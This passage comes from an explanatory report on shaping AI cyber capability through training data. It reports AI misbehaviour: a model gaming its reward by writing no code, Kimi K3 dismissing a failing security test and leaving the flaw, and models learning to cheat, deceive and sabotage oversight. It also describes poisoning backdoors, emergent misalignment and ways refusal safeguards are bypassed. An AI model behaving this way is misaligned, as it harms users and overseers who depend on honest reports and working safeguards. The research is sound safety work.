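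Zeng and colleagues make a similar point about security work in general. They accept that retrieved documents can partly make up for missing facts, but argue that a model needs dedicated training to reason about how a flaw behaves across several parts of a system. They built a specialised model, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with the problems the web agents had.

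Documents can most easily restore the missing skill in a model that programs very well but lacks facts about security. K3.1 Pro may be close to this case. Moonshot supplied source code and a short hint in its exploit test, so the released model's score of 81.0% already reflects some of the help a public record would give.

The software around a model can also add skill. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a planning agent assigned work to specialist agents. The system did 4.3 times as well as single agents on 14 vulnerabilities that were not yet publicly known. Filtering the training data does not prevent someone from building such a system around the finished model.

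Web access also makes tests of filtered models harder to interpret. *AXE* raises this problem about one exploitation study that let its agents use the internet. An agent that finds a finished exploit online has shown that it can search, which is enough for an attacker, but a developer learns little from this about what filtering removed. Evaluators would need to report scores without web access, to measure the effect of filtering, and with it, to get closer to the danger in practice.

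### Why security is a hard case for filtering

Scarce data is much less of an obstacle in security than in biology, where O'Brien and colleagues expected it to be the main one. An attacker would still have to prepare the data and know how to train a large model, but would have to discover very little.

Only one group needs to retrain an open-weight model to add the missing skill. It can then publish the new weights, which anyone can download without paying for training. Whether retraining is too expensive therefore depends on what the most capable group willing to share its results can afford, which is likely to be far more than an individual criminal can.

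Size offers some protection. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* puts K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as O'Brien's. If the $50 estimate for those models grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same run would cost

$50 × (3,000 / 6.9) ≈ $22,000

This is only a rough guide. Many large models use just part of their parameters for each token, which would lower the price, but the protein results suggest that a larger model may need more retraining. Either way, the price is a barrier for an amateur but small for a company or a government.

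There is better evidence that a weak starting model limits what retraining can achieve. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at the company tried to make it as dangerous as they could. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges. It still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level. The researchers had OpenAI's expertise and equipment, so data and computing power were probably not the main obstacles.

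That result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but less so about newer models. A strong general agent already has most of the persistence and programming skill that an attack requires, so retraining has much less to add. By Moonshot's own figures, an attacker would have to recover only 9.5 percentage points to undo the effect of its filtering, and many attackers would simply use the model without retraining it.

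Filtering might still delay less determined users and those who don't think to retrain the model. The delay would be more useful if defenders used it to fix the vulnerabilities that a retrained model could exploit.

### Published weights and hosted models

A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can do much more to stop people from restoring a missing skill.

| How a user might restore the skill | Open-weight model | Model served only by its developer |
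|---|---|---|
| Further training | Anyone with the equipment can do it privately | Possible only if the developer offers it, and the developer can inspect the data |
| Documents in the prompt | The user can supply anything unseen | The developer can check requests and block some of them |
| Search and other tools | The user chooses them | The developer controls the built-in tools, but users can paste in what they find elsewhere |

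The developer of a hosted service can also respond to misuse by suspending an account or changing the model for everyone. An attacker could still supply the missing skill through documents in the prompt, because the developer cannot always tell an attacker's request from an administrator's.

Because of this difference, published scores can overstate how much help ordinary users would get from closed models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed US models they compared with K3. The public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations during the evaluation.

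A filter is therefore easiest to undo on open-weight models, where it is needed most.

No independent retraining test of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Hy4 is known. NIST evaluated the older K3 without retraining it. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, has tested other open-weight models on individual cyber tasks and on long attacks in simulated networks, and it planned to test K3. If Moonshot shared its test, either body could retrain K3.1 Pro on security tasks and see how much work it takes to reach the 90.5% that Moonshot reported for the unfiltered version. Hy4 would be harder to assess because Sunil and Baptista report no score for an unfiltered version to use as a target.

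## Can chosen and labelled examples change how a model uses its skill?

Training on chosen examples can make a model write safer code and refuse harmful requests more precisely, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge. Researchers have measured moderate improvements in code security, though the trained models sometimes write programs that no longer work. Training a model to refuse malicious requests works only while the developer controls access to it, because anyone who has the weights can get at the knowledge again.

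### Where insecure code comes from

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) traces insecure output to pretraining on public code, in which insecure patterns are common. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts by six leading models and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

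Flawed code can affect how a model writes code even if it is a small part of the training data. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a security scanner over 113,811 Python functions from public projects, and it flagged about 6% of them. But most functions never handle a password, an untrusted file or a database. Flawed versions may be much more common among the functions that do, and a model learns to write something like a login page from those functions.

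### How insecure the code still is

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, recall that result and ask whether newer models do better. They tested 32 models from seven families on CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks that involve a security risk without mentioning it. Each model wrote 100 programs per task. The researchers ran every program on ordinary inputs and on an attack input, then calculated

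gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

In every family, the newest models wrote a larger share of secure programs than the oldest, but none closed the gap between the shares of working and secure programs. Among the newest flagship models, that gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of working programs from Google's flagship rose from 69% to 94%, and its share of secure programs rose by about as much, so the gap hardly changed. Some newer models also brought back mistakes that their predecessors had avoided.

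On Wu and colleagues' harder tasks, which range from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of a project, the six models produced working code 73.6% to 91.3% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure only 25.1% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the study and its model helped write the tests, but that model ranked in the middle.

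Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote working and secure programs 86.7% of the time on 48 other tasks, using the Sonnet 5.5 model. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities that were in large projects and took many changed lines to repair, so their figure reflects difficult cases more than everyday code.

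To help separate propensity from capability, they also ran four of the models again with one sentence added to each task asking for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure programs rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each gained about 16 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. The first three models evidently had secure-coding skill that they did not use by default, a kind of problem that chosen examples might fix. But even with the reminder, they failed on more than half of the tasks, so some of the skill was probably missing.

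The models did best at checks that depend only on the code, such as ensuring that a program does not read past the end of a list. They almost never withheld data that a reply should not reveal, and the reminder barely helped. Which data to withhold depends on who will use the program and how, and a collection of secure code snippets may not teach a model to account for this.

### One query written two ways

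Suppose a website needs to check whether a username exists in its database. A programmer can build the query by joining strings:

```
query = "SELECT 1 FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The database receives the programmer's command and the visitor's input as a single piece of text, so it cannot distinguish them. A visitor called O'Neill will break the command by accident, because the apostrophe ends the name too early. An attacker can deliberately use the same weakness to change what the command does, which is called SQL injection.

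The parameterised version keeps the two apart:

```
query = "SELECT 1 FROM users WHERE name = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the command and the name separately, so it treats the name as data whatever characters it contains.

Both versions pass an ordinary test, in which someone looks up a name like "maria". Training that rewards only working code therefore gives a model no reason to prefer the second. A developer who has both versions can train on the point where they differ. One simple loss for that position is

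L = −log p(secure) − log(1 − p(insecure))

where p(secure) is the probability that the model gives to the placeholder and p(insecure) the probability that it gives to the joined string. If the model starts at 20% and 70%, the loss is 1.61 + 1.20 = 2.81. If training moves these to 80% and 10%, the loss falls to 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. Training on the secure version alone would also raise the probability of the placeholder, but it would not single out the mistake. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) describes both approaches. A language model either writes flawed code and then repairs it, which gives a pair, or writes secure code directly.

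Xia and Alalfi tested a filtered version of this idea. They fine-tuned one copy of a small code model on all their Python functions and another on only the functions that passed the scanner. When they asked each copy for a function that looks up a username, the first inserted the name into the query text and the second used placeholders. But neither function would run without corrections, and most of the output for the other four requests was broken. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

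A model might learn a narrow habit from these pairs, such as using question marks in database queries, or it might learn the broader rule that input should never become part of a command. The broader rule is much more valuable because nobody can write a pair for every mistake.

A well-designed software library can have a similar effect without any training. In Santos de Moura's experiment, one type of task was to check the digital signature on a login token. Of the working programs, 73% of the Go ones were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The usual Python library cannot read a token unless the programmer names the signature method, so the models named it.

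### Rewards for secure code

SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023) and SafeCoder (2024) are early attempts to train models to write secure code. Both use contrasting samples and specially designed losses. SafeCoder's samples are real vulnerabilities with their repairs.

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, argue that a model should learn security rules explicitly instead of inferring them from contrasts. They train it in two stages:

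1. **Rule learning.** The model receives a coding request together with relevant security rules and hints about the likely vulnerability. It writes eight answers, each beginning with an analysis of the risks. Automatic checks discard the unsafe or incorrect ones, and the developers fine-tune the model on an answer that passed, without the hints.

2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practises on about 143,000 prompts, most of them about secure code and the rest about attack requests, ordinary programming and basic security questions. A code analyser looks for vulnerabilities, and other programs check whether the code works and whether the model has refused a harmless question.

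At first the model learned to earn the full reward by writing no code, because an answer without code contains no vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues then reduced the reward for such answers to 0.8 and kept the full reward of 1 for secure code. They kept the reward for answers without code above zero because some requests are malicious and should be refused.

The table compares PurpCode with SafeCoder and with ProSec, another training method, all applied to the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores are percentages, and higher is better in every row.

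| Measure | Original model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| Secure code, CyberSecEval | 64.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| Working and secure code, CWEval (Python) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Working code, HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Working code, MBPP+ | 68.5 | 59.0 | 70.9 | 66.4 |
| Harmless security requests answered | 90.1 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 97.9 |
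| Safe responses to attack requests | 99.1 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 96.2 |

SafeCoder's results show why researchers have to measure security and function together. It scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, which uses an analyser to look for flaws but does not check whether the program works. On CWEval, which does check, its score fell from 48% to 20%. It also refused most harmless requests, which means much of its apparent security came from failing to do what was asked.

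PurpCode avoided that problem, and its effect on ordinary coding was small. But its improvement is much less impressive on CWEval, which requires working programs. All four CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests a set of 25 tasks. If so, PurpCode solved one more task after training, and ProSec solved two more. The CyberSecEval score may also overstate PurpCode's improvement, because Liu and colleagues scored that test with the same code analyser they had used to reward the model in training. A model can learn to satisfy a particular analyser without learning to avoid flaws that the analyser misses.

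Other groups have reported weaker results for these methods. *ASTRA* (2025) reports a separate test in which neither SafeCoder nor ProSec reduced vulnerable code enough. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter PurpCode model on all of CWEval's languages, and only 30.9% of its programs were both working and secure. PurpCode's developers had concentrated on Python, and Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so neither side's figures are neutral.

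### Teaching a model to think about security

Wang and colleagues started with a sample of ordinary programming problems, without needing a collection of vulnerabilities, and had a language model pick out the 1,327 in which a security mistake was possible. A second model, DeepSeek R1, solved each problem under detailed instructions to list the kinds of flaw that might arise, write the code and then revise it. Wang and colleagues removed those instructions and fine-tuned other models on the problems, reasoning and solutions. The fine-tuned models consider security even when the user doesn't mention it.

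QwQ 32B, the strongest of the four models trained, increased its share of working and secure programs on CWEval from 48.2% to 62.2%, for less than $100. On BaxBench, which tests models on writing complete server applications, it improved from about 18% to 22%. The effect on general programming ranged from a 6.8% loss to a 2% gain across the four models.

A larger average improvement in another measure needs some care. Among the programs that worked, the secure share rose by 23.1 percentage points on CWEval, but the share of all programs that were both working and secure rose by only 9.3. The measures are related by

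working and secure = working × secure share of working programs

so the second rises much less than the first if few programs work, or if training breaks some that used to work. The second matters more to a user, who needs a program that does both.

Most encouragingly, training also helped the model avoid kinds of flaws it had not practised avoiding. Wang and colleagues trained QwQ only on injection problems, the family that includes the database query, and tested it on memory errors. It wrote code that was both working and secure more often, by roughly nine or ten points. Training on Python alone also improved security in other languages. The models had apparently learned to look for security flaws before writing code, as well as how to make particular repairs.

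A developer who filters vulnerability records out of the training data also loses the material for SafeCoder's pairs and for many of PurpCode's prompts. Wang's approach starts from ordinary programming problems, so it could still work as long as the teacher model knows about vulnerabilities and the student can follow the reasoning.

### Refusing the right requests

Training a model to write secure code does not guarantee that it will refuse to help attackers, or vice versa. In Liu's comparison, ProSec improved the security of the model's code but reduced its safe responses to attack requests from 99.1% to 82.5%. The original model already refused almost all of those requests, so the test could show a decline much more easily than an improvement.

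Token Inoculation, the marking method that Lee and colleagues propose, is aimed at the opposite mistake of refusing harmless requests. In their main experiments, on biology, they prepared the model in three steps:

1. **Score the sentences.** They gathered sentences about laboratory manipulation and sentences about clinical medicine, and used a language tool to turn each into a list of numbers. The difference between the two groups' averages gives a direction, and a sentence's hazard score is the cosine of the angle between its own numbers and that direction. A higher score means that the wording is closer to the manipulation group.

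2. **Mark the hazardous ones.** They placed a special marker before every sentence that scored above 0.15, which was 40.5% of the sentences in the hazardous documents. The model then continued pretraining on the marked text, mixed with ordinary encyclopaedia articles. It learned to predict the words after the marker but never to produce the marker itself.

3. **Train two responses to one question.** In fine-tuning, the model saw 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker followed by the answer. It also saw 500 of the same questions without the marker, followed by a refusal. About 7,000 ordinary questions and conversations helped to preserve its other skills.

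The main test used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Without the marker, as for public users, the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. Its average on general knowledge and harmless biology fell from 79.7% to 74.2%, which is about 93% of the original score. Ordinary refusal training, without the marked answers, cut hazardous accuracy to 1.9% but also reduced that average to 47.9%.

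The 93% figure is for that one model. The five models in the study kept about 78% to 101% of their general scores, and their final accuracy on the hazardous questions ranged from 17.4% to 30.2%.

To compare methods, Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one score. Safety is the share of hazardous accuracy that has gone, and utility is the share of accuracy in virology, the closest legitimate subject, that remains. For the 14-billion-parameter model, virology fell from 53.6% to 48.2%, so

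safety = 1 − 17.9 / 79.2 ≈ 0.774

utility = 48.2 / 53.6 ≈ 0.899

combined score = 2 × 0.774 × 0.899 / (0.774 + 0.899) ≈ 0.83

The best unlearning method scored 0.69. Open-ended questions revealed a weakness that multiple-choice questions don't show. The unlearned model mostly gave wrong answers instead of refusing, and 13.8% of its responses still contained details that could help someone cause harm, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation.

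The refusals were more selective but still imprecise. In the same written test, the model refused 30.1% of virology questions, compared with 48.2% after ordinary refusal training. A security team would probably look for another model if this one refused nearly a third of its legitimate questions.

Lee and colleagues also tested their claim that knowledge makes refusal more precise. They varied the share of marked training answers that were correct from 30% to 100%, and found that models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.54 over 24 runs.

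Marking sentences in pretraining contributed less than the method's name implies. The combined score was still 0.70 when no pretraining sentences were marked and the marker appeared only in fine-tuning. Riché and Warncke had already warned that in methods of this kind, almost any fixed pattern in the training data can come to trigger the behaviour that accompanies it.

### Token Inoculation in cybersecurity

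Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with security text. They replaced the sentences about laboratory manipulation with ones about hands-on technique, and the sentences about clinical medicine with conceptual or defensive ones. They marked 34.9% of the sentences in 849 hazardous documents and added 4,173 harmless security documents to keep the model from refusing too much.

Token Inoculation again preserved more useful knowledge than the alternatives at the same accuracy on hazardous questions, over the range it covered. Lee and colleagues plot the scores but don't state them, so there is no cybersecurity figure to compare with the 93%. The test was also multiple-choice, so it could not show whether the model would write an exploit.

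This way of recognising hazardous text may work less well in cybersecurity. The words that define "practical" sentences include processor instructions, common C functions and the names of debugging tools, all of which operating-system programmers use every day. The model could learn to associate the marker with low-level programming more than with attacks, and might then refuse ordinary systems work.

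### Writing conduct into pretraining text

A developer could also try to shape a model's conduct by changing its pretraining data. For example, the developer could use a language model to rewrite an account of a break-in as a lesson in how to prevent one, or add documents that describe AI systems declining to help attackers.

Lee and colleagues cite some support for the general idea. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues reduced undesirable output by putting control labels before passages in the training text, based on a score for how desirable each passage was. Lee and colleagues also take *Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 paper by Maini and colleagues, as evidence that removing hazardous data can make a model harder to align. More recent work, called alignment pretraining, also tries to instil good conduct during pretraining. There seem to be no published results for safety pretraining or alignment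 pretraining on secure code or hacking.

Rewriting security text as lessons in prevention would probably leave much of a model's skill at attacking in place, because a good lesson has to explain the flaw. The textbook-style rewrites that Ovadia and colleagues used also helped make their models better at security.

### The knowledge is still there

The main objection to all of these methods is that they leave the dangerous skill in the weights, where someone can recover it. Lee's own measurements confirm that the skill remains. With the marker supplied, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 80.4% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, slightly more than before training. Extra refusal training made little difference. After a further round on jailbreak prompts, the model answering in its own words got only 1.3% of hazardous questions right without the marker but 43.6% with it, about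 as many as the original model.

The researchers reply that the public cannot supply the marker, because the company's software places it at the start of the model's response, where users cannot write. When they typed the marker into the question instead, the model refused 88.8% of the time, slightly more than without it. This is a reasonable defence for a hosted model, though the company then has to guard the marker as well as the weights.

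Lee and colleagues did not design Token Inoculation for open-weight models or test whether retraining removes the refusals. An attacker might not need to retrain the model, since someone who runs it can put the marker wherever they like. The method could then make the knowledge easier to reach than ordinary refusal training does.

Liu and colleagues tested whether prompts could make PurpCode respond unsafely. University teams had tried to break the smaller version in a competition, and Liu's group replayed 1,000 of their conversations to the 32-billion-parameter version. It responded safely to 98.2% of those that sought help with attacks. It also withstood 95.7% of attempts by an automated search for jailbreaks, compared with 14.1% for Qwen3-32B. It was weakest against a method that approaches the harmful request gradually over several messages, resisting it 87.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues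 suspect this is because they used only single-message prompts in reinforcement learning.

PurpCode does not test retraining either, but this hardly matters because its model is based on an open-weight Qwen model. An attacker who wants to avoid its refusals can download the original.

The objection is much weaker for insecure code. Someone who asks for a login page wants it to be secure and has no reason to undo the training. A company might still undo it by accident if it fine-tunes the model on its own old software and brings back the habits that the developer had trained out. Examples of insecure code can sometimes change a model's behaviour outside coding too.

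Agents also have to behave well throughout a long task. Wu's security experts found that Kimi K3 sometimes wrote a test that exposed a security problem in its own code, then dismissed the test as too strict and left the problem in place. Lee and Liu tested refusals with single questions and short conversations. Neither group tested whether a model that refuses to write an exploit on request would also avoid using one when avoiding it made a job harder to finish.

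## Can a developer know what the training data will teach?

A developer can predict part of what a data set will teach from its subject matter, but some effects are surprising. Models have given violent advice after training on insecure code, and have begun to express a preference for an animal after training on lists of numbers. Tools for tracing a behaviour to particular documents now run on large data sets, but they often pick out the wrong documents.

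### Documents that could go either way

Filtering, marking and rewriting training data all require someone to decide what a document could be used for. In security, they often can't tell from the document alone.

Suppose the maintainers of an image viewer fix a flaw and add a test that opens a damaged picture, which crashed the old version and should not crash the new one. One labeller would call the test defensive because it stops the flaw from returning, while another would call it offensive because the picture still crashes every copy without the fix.

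Ordinary code is harder still, because it usually has no label. A short program that encrypts every file in a folder and deletes the originals could belong to a secure archiving tool or to ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. Someone who can see the rest of the project can usually tell which, but if the collection includes only that one file from the project, two careful labellers could reasonably disagree.

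A written rule would make the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more useful. If developers filter out everything that works against unrepaired software as offensive, they also remove the tests that could teach a model to check a repair. Chen and colleagues, who filtered weapons text at Anthropic, say it is an open question how precisely developers can target dual-use information. They suspect their rules-based classifier did badly on real documents partly because harm is too nuanced to specify in a prompt. Their fine-tuned classifier learned from labelled examples instead, but in security someone would first have to settle disputes over how to label the examples. No published study seems to have measured how often security experts agree on such labels.

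Checking the text a filter has flagged by hand can show that the filter removes the right kind of text, but not how much it misses. Chen and colleagues reviewed samples that their filter had flagged and found that the samples matched the material they wanted to remove.

### What a good classifier leaves behind

Even with perfect labels, a small error rate matters in a large collection. In this invented example, a developer has 1 billion documents, of which 2 million are offensive. The classifier catches 95% of the offensive documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

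offensive documents left in = 2,000,000 × 0.05 = 100,000

harmless documents removed = 998,000,000 × 0.01 = 9,980,000

The filter removes 1.9 million offensive documents and nearly 10 million harmless ones, so about five in six of the documents it removes are harmless. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.19% for half of the removed documents to be offensive.

A filter that wrongly removed 1% of the harmless documents would remove a much larger share of some kinds than others, because a classifier is much more likely to flag a bug report than a recipe. If the collection held 30 million documents on debugging, system administration and defence, and nine-tenths of the false alarms fell on them, the filter would remove about 30% of that material.

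Disputed labels could matter more than the classifier's errors. If experts disagreed about one in ten of the 2 million "offensive" documents, 200,000 documents would be in dispute, twice as many as the filter misses.

### What 250 documents can do

Whether the remaining 100,000 documents matter depends on how much a model can learn from a small number of examples. Part of the answer comes from research on poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour.

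Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a project involving Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the data. They tried to teach the models a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

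With 250 documents the method worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no noticeable difference. Its 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, out of roughly 260 billion:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison. The number of documents also mattered more when Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

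None of these experiments tested code. The altered documents all taught one simple link between a phrase and a response, whereas writing an exploit takes many different steps. The results therefore don't show that 250 overlooked exploit write-ups could teach a model to hack. The study does show that a developer can't dismiss a group of documents just because it is a tiny fraction of the collection. It also shows a limit of filtering by subject, since a filter for hacking material isn't designed to remove gibberish.

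Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic safety training, and in one experiment further training on clean text weakened it. They also left more complex behaviour, such as an agent's actions, to later work. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since studied agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. For code models, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, report that poisoning can succeed with a very small share of poisoned data and without harming performance on ordinary tasks. A developer would therefore not notice it from normal coding scores.

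### Insecure code and behaviour outside coding

Training data can also have broad effects that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a vulnerability. The requests did not ask for insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

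Betley's group also trained comparison models. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code presented as educational. The educational version is the more informative control because the model still learned to write flawed code. The two insecure-code datasets differed in what the conversation implied about the assistant, which was either helping someone study a flaw or slipping one into a stranger's program.

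A filter that judges only the code would treat the two versions alike. The result somewhat supports labelling and rewriting, since it suggests that a few words of context can change what a model learns from the same kind of example. However, Domingues and colleagues cite later work in which some remedies only hid the problem. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

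Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found that wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had a stronger effect than insecure code, perhaps because of how they had generated the data. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to catch by reading the data, did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice.

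Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when the scoring program rewarded bad answers. In a separate experiment, models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They deceived people more and were more likely to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned. This is a risk in RL environments, where a badly written test can reward cheating without the developer noticing.

Once someone had found the misalignment that insecure code had caused, fine-tuning on just 200 benign examples fully suppressed it.

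### How often it happens

Misalignment rates vary widely with the model, the data and the test. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Insecure code often has a weaker effect. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets, and the models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions researchers usually ask.

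Those models had still changed. Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, on a scale that adjusts for how common each was before fine-tuning:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always behaves badly. To take invented percentages, if a model gave discriminatory answers 40% of the time before training and 50.8% afterwards, the shift would be 0.108 / 0.6 = 0.18. The researchers measured the same average shift in discrimination after training on insecure code. A developer who relied on the usual eight questions would have missed this shift.

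Some models were much more susceptible than others. The average shift across all data sets and behaviours was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and susceptibility had no clear relationship to model size. The Qwen result may partly reflect the training method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In Qwen, the added weights covered fewer of the relevant parts of the model. The researchers also trained each combination only once and used language models to grade the answers.

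It is also unclear how much this matters for a full training run. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' argument that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. Wang's group found that the effect depended on the share of incorrect examples in the mixture. Public code contains plenty of secure programs, so the insecure ones probably don't have this effect in pretraining. A greater risk is a specialised fine-tuning set, such as a collection of vulnerable programs for security research or a company's old software.

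### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the effect to "personas", kinds of character that a model learns from its pretraining text. They used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, then looked for features that became more active after training on bad examples. One responded to toxic characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. On this account, training on insecure code makes the model more likely to act like a character who would write such code on purpose.

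Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant internal pattern before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuning uses a pattern the model already has. If these accounts are right, emergent misalignment is partly caused by fiction that no security filter would remove.

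Others emphasise the training process. Reddy and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that a model learns to be generally bad more easily than it learns to be bad only at code. The explanations may be compatible. Domingues and colleagues point out that each rests on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet been able to test them against each other.

Early evidence suggests that developers could foresee the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well-aligned its answer would be afterwards. In Wang's experiments, the toxic feature sometimes revealed a problem before the ordinary tests did. A developer could check for this feature during training, but it would only detect that kind of problem.

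### Preferences that pass through numbers

Some effects leave nothing for a reader to find in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text that appears unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
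2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud's group found that a student model trained on a teacher's numbers picked up the teacher's preference when both started from the same model, but they did not find this between models with independent starting weights. Their mathematical analysis suggests that when the two start with the same weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any text also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. Learning to imitate the numbers can therefore also give the student the preference.

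Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether the teacher and student must come from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many pairs of small models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students developed a stronger preference than any comparison student, and among those the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of the students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Sharing a starting model therefore seems to affect the strength of the transfer more than whether it happens. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

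Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, and it usually faded when the opening instructions changed. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the instructions it had seen in training, but 12.9% with none. Tang and colleagues dispute the first finding because they saw the effect when training all the weights of a small model.

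The signal may be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared. In small Pythia models, the random lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers presumably mattered more in those models.

These experiments mostly tested preferences for favourite animals, and none tested hacking. A slight preference is also much simpler than the ability to write an exploit, so the results don't establish that hacking skill could pass through lists of numbers. A tendency to cut corners or comply with attackers seems more likely to pass this way. A developer who makes filtered and unfiltered versions of one base model would be wise not to train the filtered version on the unfiltered version's output.

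Inspecting the text is even less adequate when the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write text without animal names while the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token. The preference still transferred, but much less when the researchers left animal names out of the loss. An unfiltered teacher might similarly pass on some security knowledge through its probabilities, even if the student's text contains none.

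### Learning from another company's model

Developers already use a lot of model-written data, including the paraphrased security documents that Ovadia's group used to add security skill. Such data may also have gaps that the developer did not choose. One possible example is Kimi K3, which is weak at exploits. The Decoder's unproven explanation is that Moonshot trained it on Claude answers containing little advanced hacking.

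The test results fit this hypothesis. The Decoder reports that K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20 when tested without their safeguards. The US models' answers to the public would rarely show such skills.

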